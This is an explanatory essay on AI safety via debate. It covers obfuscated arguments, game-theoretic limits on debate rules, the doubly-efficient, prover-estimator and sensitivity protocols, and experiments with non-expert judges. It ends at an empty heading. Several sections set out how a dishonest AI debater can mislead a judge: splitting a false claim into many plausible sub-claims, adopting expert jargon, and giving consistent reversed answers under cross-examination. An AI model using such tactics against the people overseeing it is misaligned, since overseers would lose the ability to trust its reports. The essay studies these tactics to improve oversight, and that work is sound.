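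Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what they meant by their words. In one debate, whether "the iceberg" included the air bubble depended on which part of the argument was under attack.

The researchers changed the rules to prevent this. Each round focused on a single disputed claim from the round before. A debater could also question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy had no access to the later argument, so it could not adjust its definitions to suit. Human players can't be copied, so they had to approximate this, for example by going back to an earlier round and replaying the debate.

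These rules seemed to help with evasion and ambiguity, but some arguments were too complicated for either debater to analyse. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

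Barnes and colleagues had deliberately avoided questions whose answers rest on experience alone. They did not expect debate to work when a debater knows that something happens but not why. They had trouble with a puzzle about a slinky, for example, because videos showed what it does but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. The debates that failed were therefore about questions whose answers the debaters could explain, which should have been easier.

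### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano at the end of 2020, named this the obfuscated arguments problem and described how to produce such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim related to the answer it has to defend. The sub-claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It must also sound like something an honest debater would say, and support the answer substantially if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports each of these two statements in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many useful falsehoods that the wrong answer follows easily.

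The recipe is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A with an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false; if A is true, the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one claim is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano show how to split both claims again so that exactly one of the resulting four is false, each with equal probability, and the splitting can continue to any depth. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true. The honest debater knows that F is false, so it knows that one of these claims is false, but it has to guess at every split and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

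The other illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that are extremely hard to recover from it. The question is whether the number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, it could factor RSA-2048.

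The dishonest debater can make the same complaint in return, claiming that the proof about the test contains an error it can't locate. The judge now has two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one, so checking a few steps won't distinguish them.

Barnes and Christiano don't think debate would fail in this case. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding an error in a proof about primality testing is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find an error would then be evidence for the proof. In the physics debates, the two sides' arguments looked much more alike.

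One reason is that the honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano drew some of them as trees of claims, which already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. A tree about icebergs had more than 20 when at most one branch had reached a claim that needed no further support.

The debaters also disagreed very little about the final claims. The largest disagreement in the honest trees was between stated probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

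The bar was so high because of the scoring rule, which rewarded debaters on a logarithmic scale for giving more probability to whatever was true. If the honest debater says 99.9 per cent and the opponent says 96, the honest debater scores ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04, more than the opponent when the claim is true, and ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7, less when it is false. A judge who gives the claim a probability of p will favour the honest debater only if 0.04p is greater than 3.7(1 − p), so p must be above about 98.9 per cent.

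Such small differences matter because they compound. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims all being true, and each has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of 97 per cent. If each claim has a probability of 96 per cent, that falls to 29 per cent. The funding officer would have to distinguish a 99.9 per cent claim about silver paint from a 96 per cent one.

The finding lowered expectations for debate. The original theorem covered PSPACE, and the rule about questioning earlier copies had extended it to a larger class, but both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where one side can write out a full proof of manageable length and a checker using random numbers can verify it. A model trained to imitate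 the judge could check every line of such a proof, so there would be little need for a complicated debate.

They also saw a possible exception for arguments so robust that they could be wrong only if they contained many flaws, since a random search would then find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later built a protocol around a condition of this kind. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists obfuscated arguments among the remaining problems and describes ways of avoiding them as an area of active research.

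How often the problem would arise in practice is uncertain. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that a practised debater could produce obfuscated arguments in general, but had judged so after writing a number of them and looking them over. She thought an expert might find some of them fishy in mechanics, where arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces, but she would have no such feeling for quantum physics. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The logic example proves that obfuscated arguments can exist, but the claim that dishonest debaters can make them for most questions rests on the team's own judgement.

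### What experts know but cannot argue

Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that people and models have broadly two ways of knowing something. They can reason step by step, as in logic or calculation, or generalise from data, by recognising patterns or updating probabilities. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning, but the experimenter's judgement about the dip is a generalisation from having seen many curves.

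They also observed that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident of far more claims than they can convince a layperson of. To bring a layperson to the same confidence, an expert would have to write an argument of reasonable length in which the layperson could verify every step. Experts usually reach the answer through concepts that shorten the reasoning, such as conservation of energy, and the argument is much longer without them. An expert could try to justify the concepts first, but may trust them because they have worked before, not because they were derived from simpler principles.

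This is an impression from running debates, and Barnes and Christiano don't put a number on it. But it explains why the judge can't catch an obfuscated argument by asking whether the debater reasoned that way. An honest debater who used an intuitive shortcut has to leave it out or defend it, so its argument won't match its reasoning either.

### Two failures, and how one leads to the other

In the debate about the dip, the debaters find the disputed claim within a few rounds, but the judge can't check it. This differs from an obfuscated argument, where the judge could check any step but neither debater can find the faulty one.

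These failures need different remedies. A judge with unlimited time could read every step of an obfuscated physics argument and find the flaw, but would learn nothing from more time looking at the dip. An experienced experimenter in the judge's place would settle the claim about the dip in seconds, but would probably do no better with an obfuscated argument than the two expert debaters who had already failed to find its flaw.

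One rule from the physics debates also shows the difference. When each debater said that the other had made a mistake, either could give up a small part of its score to choose which claim to examine next. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up these points because it wins them back once the debate gets there. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't know which claim to choose, so it gives up points without getting any closer to the mistake. In the debate about the dip, it can go straight to the right claim, but it still loses the points because the officer can't see that it is right.

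A debater who tries to make a tacit claim checkable can end up in an obfuscated argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, models this formally, with one oracle for human judgement and another for the AI's learned heuristics, which can answer some questions that people can't. Human judgement and AI heuristics are both computations, so a widely held thesis in computer science implies that people could reproduce an AI's heuristic in steps they can judge. The reproduction would be at most polynomially longer, but that can still be far too long. If an AI has condensed its training data into a quick heuristic, the version that people can judge might be about as long as the training data.

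The debaters can try to expand only the step in dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that rest on the AI's heuristics, and justifying each one takes 1,000 steps that a human can judge. Writing out everything would take a million steps. If the honest debater can point to the one step that is wrong, the debaters need only the original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that justify the disputed one. The dishonest debater can prevent this by using questions that the AI's heuristics can't answer, and stating answers anyway. If one answer is wrong, neither debater knows which, and the honest debater may have to check all million steps.

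The same thing could happen in the debate about the dip. Suppose the honest debater explains how the silver paint cracked, and its opponent replies with thirty plausible steps about how electrons in the film change state at 40 kelvin. The honest debater recognises a bad contact, so it knows the conclusion is false, but that doesn't tell it which step is wrong, because it never thought about the dip in those terms.

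It could still object that the opponent's account looks contrived. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed something similar, a second debate about whether the dishonest argument is obfuscated. Someone replying agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the expert's only reason might be that they had done many physics problems and one approach "feels cleaner". The officer would then have to judge whether an explanation of electrons in thin films is contrived, which again takes an expert.

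## Can any debate rules keep the more plausible answer from winning?

The honest debater loses the debate about the dip because its opponent can assert the contrary just as easily. Under fairly simple assumptions, no change to the rules can fix this, including adding rounds, penalising contradictions or letting the debaters question each other. Better rules would have to exploit a case where one of these assumptions fails.

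### A limit on every set of rules

The argument is derived from a standard theorem in game theory and is not a published result about AI debate. Suppose the judge has to choose between two answers, each debater gains exactly what the other loses, and both debaters know which answer is true. Suppose also that whichever answer is true, each debater can send the same messages, with the same effort and risk and the same effect on the judge. The last round of the debate about the dip was like this.

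Under any debate rules, and for any method the judge might use to reach a verdict, each debater chooses a plan, which is a complete set of instructions for what to say in every situation. Each pair of plans gives some probability that the judge picks the more plausible answer. These probabilities form a table with a row for each plan of the debater defending the more plausible answer and a column for each plan of its opponent. Under the assumptions, the table is the same whether the more plausible answer is true or false.

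One debater wants this probability to be high and the other wants it to be low. John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) shows that every finite table of this kind has a value, v. The debater defending the plausible answer can guarantee at least a probability v of winning by choosing among its plans at random in the right proportions, and its opponent can hold that probability to at most v in the same way. When both play optimally, the plausible answer therefore wins with probability v, whether or not it is true. The debaters may have several optimal plans and may choose among them according to the truth, but every optimal pair gives the same v.

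Let p be the share of questions on which the more plausible answer is right. The judge is right with probability v on those questions and 1 − v on the others, so

accuracy = p·v + (1 − p)(1 − v).

Because p is more than one half, accuracy rises with v and peaks at p when v is 1. A judge who ignores the debate and always picks the plausible answer also has accuracy p.

Suppose the more plausible answer is right on 90 questions out of 100 and wins the debate with probability v, whether or not it is right. The judge then gets 10 + 80v questions right on average. If v = 1, the judge gets 90 right and misses the ten where the less plausible answer is correct. Lowering v to 0.9 recovers one of those ten on average but loses nine of the other 90, so the total falls to 82.

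Here p is how often the plausible answer is right, which may differ from the judge's prior. A judge might be 90 per cent confident in answers that are right only 40 per cent of the time. A judge who always picks those answers would be 40 per cent accurate, and the debates alone would not reveal the mistake.

The limit also applies only to skilled debaters. An unskilled debater may lie in ways the judge can detect, so an experiment with poorly trained debaters can produce better results than the same rules would after more training.

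### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send and nobody can check them. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied an informed sender who advises a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender can convey rough information if the two want similar things. For example, an adviser who always wants slightly more spending than the minister does can credibly say "a lot" or "a little", but can't credibly give an exact figure. As their interests diverge, the messages become vaguer until they convey nothing.

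A debater wants the judge to pick its assigned answer whether or not that answer is true, so it shares no interest with a judge who wants the right one. Adding a second debater with the opposite interest doesn't give either debater a shared interest with the judge. Rewarding debaters for honesty would, but the person giving the reward would need some way to tell when they were honest.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the opposite case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), where the parties can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what evidence a party could have will assume the worst if the party withholds it, so the party does better to disclose it. If the decision-maker is less sophisticated, competition between the parties can still bring out the facts, because any fact one party wants to hide is useful to its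 opponent.

This is close to the original hope for AI debate, but tacit knowledge undermines both mechanisms. An honest expert who recognises a bad contact has no document to disclose. The officer can't treat the missing explanation as a sign of dishonesty, because honest experts can't explain their tacit knowledge either.

### What checkable facts can do

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey applied the idea of checkable facts to AI debate. In their model, called feature debate, a world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each states an answer for the value of some function of those features. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge starts with correct probabilities for every possible world, updates on each revealed feature and ends with an estimate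 of the function's value. Each debater loses points the further its answer is from that estimate, and gains points the further its opponent's answer is from it. The model leaves out lies about features, because the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, the honest debater wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features have the value 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge's estimate stays at its prior of one half until the last relevant feature is revealed, and a debater who benefits from the doubt can spend its turns on irrelevant ones. Both debaters then do best to answer "one half", even though they know the truth.

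Debate works best when each fact bears on the answer independently of the others. The judge can then multiply the likelihood ratios, and each debater reveals its strongest facts first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true answer has a prior of 10 per cent. The honest debater has facts that each favour the truth by 3 to 1, and its opponent has genuine but misleading facts that each favour the wrong answer by 2 to 1. Each pair of facts multiplies the odds on the truth by 1.5. After five facts each, the judge's probability for the true answer is 46 per cent. After six, it is 56 per cent and the honest debater wins. Checkable facts can therefore overturn a strong prior if the debate is long enough and the honest debater doesn't run out of facts.

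Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But passing this test doesn't show that a debate is sound. In the debate about the dip, the officer would side with the prior whichever debater spoke last.

Feature debate assumes that the judge knows what every feature implies. The officer can already see the curve but doesn't know the likelihood ratio for its shape. An experienced experimenter has learned roughly what that ratio is but may be unable to justify it. The model shows how debaters can bring facts to a judge who understands them, but it leaves out the experimenter's judgement of the ratio, which the officer needs.

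### Making it harder to lie

A judge could still beat the limit with a check that works only some of the time. Suppose a check catches 30 per cent of dishonest debaters and never flags an honest one. In the example with 100 questions, the judge should pick the plausible answer unless the check catches its defender. The judge then gets three of the ten questions with counterintuitive answers right and still gets the other 90 right, so accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent.

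False alarms can cancel this gain. If the check also accuses 5 per cent of honest debaters, an accusation is six times as likely when the debater is lying. The plausible answer started with odds of 9 to 1, and an accusation against its defender lowers them only to 9 to 6, so the judge should still pick it. In 100 debates, acting on every accusation would recover three counterintuitive truths but lose four or five ordinary ones.

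Cross-examination is one way to build such a check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the debaters and the judge can question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. If the copies are inventing a story, they may contradict each other on details they did not prepare, which should not happen if they are describing what they know. This gives the honest debater an advantage if keeping a lie consistent takes more work than telling the truth.

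The extra work may be small for a capable liar. Suppose the officer shows several copies of the dishonest debater a set of old curves and asks which ones look like bad contacts. Each copy recognises the bad contacts and can apply the same rule, such as always giving the opposite answer. Their answers will agree as well as honest ones would, and without a record of what caused the old curves, the officer can't tell which debater's answers are reversed. Cross-examination works better on a story with many checkable parts than on a bare verdict, which has almost none and so gives a liar very little to contradict.

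Whether lying remains a disadvantage after training depends on where the disadvantage comes from. If lying is hard because the debater struggles to keep its story straight, training will make it easier. If the model has some aversion to lying, training it to win may remove that too. Other disadvantages come from the question itself. For example, a debater who claims that a number is not prime can win by naming two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, and no amount of skill lets a liar do this for a prime.

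*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models review around costs of this second kind. A person checks a single AI's claims, and a passed check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. For example, an organiser reviewing a conference timetable can pick one of its J requirements at random and use fixed records to check whether the timetable meets it. If the timetable breaks any requirement, the check detects a violation with probability at least 1/J.

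The model also allows for mistakes by the reviewer, which limits how many checks are worth doing. If each check exposes a false claim with probability 1/4, a false claim passes eleven checks only about 4 per cent of the time, before counting the reviewer's errors. But a true claim has to pass them too, and a reviewer who carries out each check correctly 95 per cent of the time gets all eleven right only 57 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues leave the chance of exposing a false claim to be worked out for each application. Nobody can calculate it for the officer's question about the dip, because that question can't be answered by checking a random choice from a set of known requirements.

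### The human-judgement oracle

The theorems about debate show that the truth can win, but this doesn't contradict the limit. Each theorem models human judgement as an oracle whose answer to a sub-claim depends on whether the sub-claim is true, which breaks the symmetry at the last step. The theorems then show how debaters can reduce a long argument to a question for the oracle without using too much computation or human time.

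The original debate theorem assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate. One debater, Alice, writes out a complete argument whose steps are either calculations or questions for a person. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing than solving the problem alone would take, and the number of questions for people stays fixed however long the argument becomes. This holds even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

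One example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study for having a clear methodological flaw and states that people would agree with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. So the two debaters are arguing about how people would rate the study.

Because these estimates are never exact, the 2024 theorem also requires that small errors in them do not change the conclusion much. An average over many people's answers meets this condition, but a conclusion that depends on whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one mistaken answer reverses it.

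*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. Suppose Alice claims to have done a calculation of about a million simple logical steps, and writes down the result of each one. Bob needs 20 bits to say which step is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, the disputed result and the two inputs to that step, which makes 23 bits. More generally, for any kind of question that a debate of practical length can settle, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

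This measure is about the amount of reading. The dispute over the dip scores very well on it because the officer has only one short claim to consider.

### Estimating where the error might be

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw, but only by requiring Alice to write out an argument that people could check in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to avoid them without this requirement. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable the sub-claims are, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and in the last round the judge's answer replaces Bob's next estimate. Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the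 direction of his error, and gains more when the error is larger.

Alice gains very little from a flawed argument if she can't locate the flaw either. Suppose she hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent probability of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point.

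Letting Bob be unsure can also hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion needs 50 sub-claims to be true, and all of them are. Bob says that exactly one is false, which would make her conclusion certainly false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for each sub-claim is only 2 percentage points too low, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any one of them.

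The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest Alice only if she can find a stable decomposition. Suppose each sub-claim, considered separately, has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, so ρ is the largest factor by which errors can grow from one level to the next. In the example with 50 sub-claims, ρ is 50.

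This is the corrected definition, from the July 2026 version. An earlier version limited errors in conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. In the example, each sub-claim on its own is only 2 per cent likely to be false, but Bob's story implies that if the first 49 are true, the last must be false. His errors are small in the separate probabilities but very large in the conditional ones, so a limit on conditional errors would not have covered his strategy.

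If every decomposition Alice can find is unstable, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact values of many imprecise judgements. A false argument still loses on average whether or not it is stable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

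### Ninety-nine papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides the sub-claim they have reached.

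In one example, an AI system has carried out a social science project, and Alice defends its claim that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support it. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so she must be wrong about at least 17. If Bob picks one of her 66 papers at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26 per cent, of picking one she is wrong about. Ten independent attempts would catch her at least once about 95 per cent of the time.

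If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error reverses the majority. Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1 in 50 per attempt, and ten attempts would find it only 18 per cent of the time. Under the rules, he can reject this argument as too sensitive.

The general measure, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability. Each sub-claim gets a weight, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, any set that overturns the majority includes at least 17 of them, so each supporting paper can have a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

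Bob picks sub-claims at random in proportion to their weights, so he doesn't need to know which ones are false. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong form a set that overturns it. Their total weight is therefore at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers only on average across many questions. An honest debater who follows the rules does well whatever its opponent does.

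Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. In their proof, the checker sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help, but can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. If the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different, the checker must ask at least 0.8ρᵈ of them to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. For an argument with three levels, that means about 50 questions when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 50. Doing better would require knowing something about how people reach their judgements, beyond the judgements themselves. Theorists get stronger results for computer programs by using the program's code, but nobody has the equivalent of that code for a person.

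### A single decisive claim

The definitions imply that a conclusion resting on a single expert judgement is stable, even though one error overturns it. Li and colleagues do not discuss this case. If the conclusion is true exactly when one sub-claim is true, every set of sub-claims that overturns it must include that one. Giving that sub-claim a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0 is enough, so ρ is 1, the lowest value possible for a conclusion that depends on anything. The conclusion is wrong exactly as often as the decisive sub-claim is, so the error does not grow.

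The table applies the definition to four kinds of conclusion. The last column gives the average number of debates Bob could need to catch a false answer, assuming three levels with the same ρ at each.

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Debates to catch a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive claim | 1 | 1 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 in support | 3.9 | 59 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in support | 50 | 125,000 |
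| All 99 claims to be true | 99 | 970,299 |

The debate about the dip belongs in the first row. Alice's argument easily passes the sensitivity test, Bob picks the claim about the dip's shape with certainty, and the oracle, who in this debate is the funding officer, settles it.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If the officer thinks that this shape indicates a change in the film, that is the right answer under the analysis. A debater who correctly says that a contact failed then counts as dishonest, and the theorem guarantees that this debater will lose. Training would teach the debaters to predict what the officer thinks.

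The oracle doesn't have to be the officer. If an experienced experimenter took the officer's place, the theorems would work as intended. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow an oracle to include sensor readings or search results. But the right answer then comes from the expert or the instrument, and the debate only finds the question to put to them. This doesn't help when the AI systems recognise something that no available person does.

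These protocols therefore reject a true conclusion that depends on 50 of 99 papers, even if the judge would assess nearly all of those papers correctly, but they accept a conclusion that depends on one claim the judge can't assess at all. Stability limits how much errors grow as the debaters combine claims, but not how often the judge is wrong about the individual claims.

The 2024 paper leaves open whether debate could work with an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions. A protocol might tolerate such errors if the debaters could reach the same conclusion through several questions and most of the oracle's answers were right. When a step rests on an expert's tacit judgement, there may be only one question, and if the judge is wrong about it, there are no other answers to correct the error.

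## What have experiments found when judges lack the expertise?

No debate experiment published since 2022 appears to isolate a tacit judgement. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge, so they choose questions that a text, a scientific source or a set of test cases can settle. The decisive step in these debates is usually a fact or an inference that a debater can spell out. But the experiments do show how non-experts respond when, like the funding officer, they can't check a claim.

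### Quoting from a hidden text

In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a passage. Results improved when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Julian Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which debaters could use certified quotations from a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found gains with language models as debaters and judges. The gains mostly disappeared when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In that setting, according to Carro and colleagues, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

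Debaters can choose which passages to quote, but they can't invent them, because the judge can check that a quotation is certified. The judge still has to infer the answer from the passage, but most readers can do that. These experiments therefore mainly test whether debate can bring the right evidence to a judge who will understand it. The funding officer already has the evidence, the curve, but doesn't know what it means.

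### Facts the judge can't look up

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, including quantum computers, exoplanets and nuclear fusion. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction. The judges had no quotations to rely on.

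Each judge first chose between two general claims, for example that someone had or had not achieved controlled fusion. The judge then chose between the two specific statements, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers told judges not to look anything up. Another group questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate. The study collected 507 human judgements. In the table, "after" means after the debate or consultancy but before any group discussion. The last column covers only judges who began with the false general claim.

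| What the judges did | Judges | Right before | Right after | Right after, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51% | 49% | 34% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 44% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 51% | 58% | 48% |
| Read a debate before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 48% |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 40% |

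The main result is in the second row, where accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Of the 92 judges, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it, a statistically significant difference. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

The gain looks large partly because this group started with unusually low accuracy. Accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent across the 324 people in the three groups who read a debate and then answered the question it was about. Among the 143 of them who began with the false general belief, it rose from 28 to 44 per cent, so most still ended up with the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the improvement in the third row was not significant.

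The debates favoured the truth to some extent. Before the debates, 65 per cent of judges with a true general belief and 72 per cent of those with a false one gave the specific answer that matched it. Afterwards, the figures were 70 and 56 per cent. If honesty had given a debater no advantage, these last two figures would have been about equal, assuming judges held true and false beliefs equally firmly.

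This doesn't contradict the limit on debate rules, which applies when the debaters are skilled and honesty gives neither an advantage. Claude Opus 4.5 had no training in winning these debates. The researchers had to instruct both debaters to stick to a consistent line, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. The honest debater could also mention things the judge might half remember, such as Concorde, to show that American policy had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight. Its opponent had to argue as if no such aircraft worked. The honest debater in the dispute about the dip has nothing comparable to mention.

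The decisive step in these debates was a fact anyone with a search engine could have checked. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, and some are debatable. For example, one general claim they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views. They recruited judges with differing beliefs and used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, so a published source could again settle the decisive step. Debate again did better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues report larger gains for their own human judges, whose accuracy was lower to begin with.

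### Sounding like an expert

A debater who can't prove a claim can still make it sound authoritative. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much this matters by having 369 people each judge one of 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect that readers of the story had found most suspicious. Neither could invent evidence, so the decisive step was an inference from facts that both sides accepted.

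In 64 of the debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical manipulation. That side repeated early information to anchor the judge's thinking, lengthened its arguments, used logical fallacies or adopted professional-sounding jargon. The honest side used each manipulation in some debates, and the dishonest side used it in others.

Together, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67 per cent of the time when using a manipulation, and 50 per cent when the second speaker used one. No single manipulation had a significant effect. The estimate for jargon was 7.2 points (−3.9 to 17.8), which is compatible with no effect or a large one. Jargon matters for tacit judgements because a dishonest debater can copy an expert's vocabulary without having the expert's judgement.

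Liu and colleagues kept each manipulated debate only if it shifted at least one of six AI models towards the manipulated side and shifted none away. They rewrote the debates that failed this test. Their result therefore probably overstates the effect of ordinary jargon or padding. It may be a better guide to what a trained debater would do, because training against a model judge also favours whatever sways that judge.

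Which debater was honest seems to have had little influence on the verdicts. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, so about six in ten sided with the first speaker in either case. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, and there were only four stories. The honest debater may have had a stronger case in the two stories where it spoke first.

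Of the 242 judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Attention to physical evidence may help, or such evidence may have been easier to find in the debates with an obvious answer.

### When judges do their own research

A judge might try to make up for missing expertise by reading about the subject. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works, although their main experiment used a single AI adviser and no debate. They gave 106 people 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half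 also received research questions, written by GPT-4, that were meant to help them check its answer.

The research questions did not help. Participants who received them got 73 per cent of answers right, and the others got 74 per cent. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so accepting its answer would have worked about as well as 20 minutes of research.

After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many took finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39 per cent of its suggested research questions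 were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues tried a simple form of debate in an earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. Participants could chat with the model, and half also saw its arguments for both possible answers. That half got 73 per cent of questions right, compared with 69 per cent for those who only chatted. The model alone got 75 per cent right, so neither group did better than it would have by deferring to the model. In a full debate, the judge can't simply defer to the expert, because two equally expert systems disagree.

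These subjects are closer to professional expertise than detective stories are. Experts wrote or verified the answers, and most of the questions probably depended on a rule or fact that an expert could cite. Some of the surgery questions may have required clinical judgement, but the results don't separate those from the rest.

### Panels of judges

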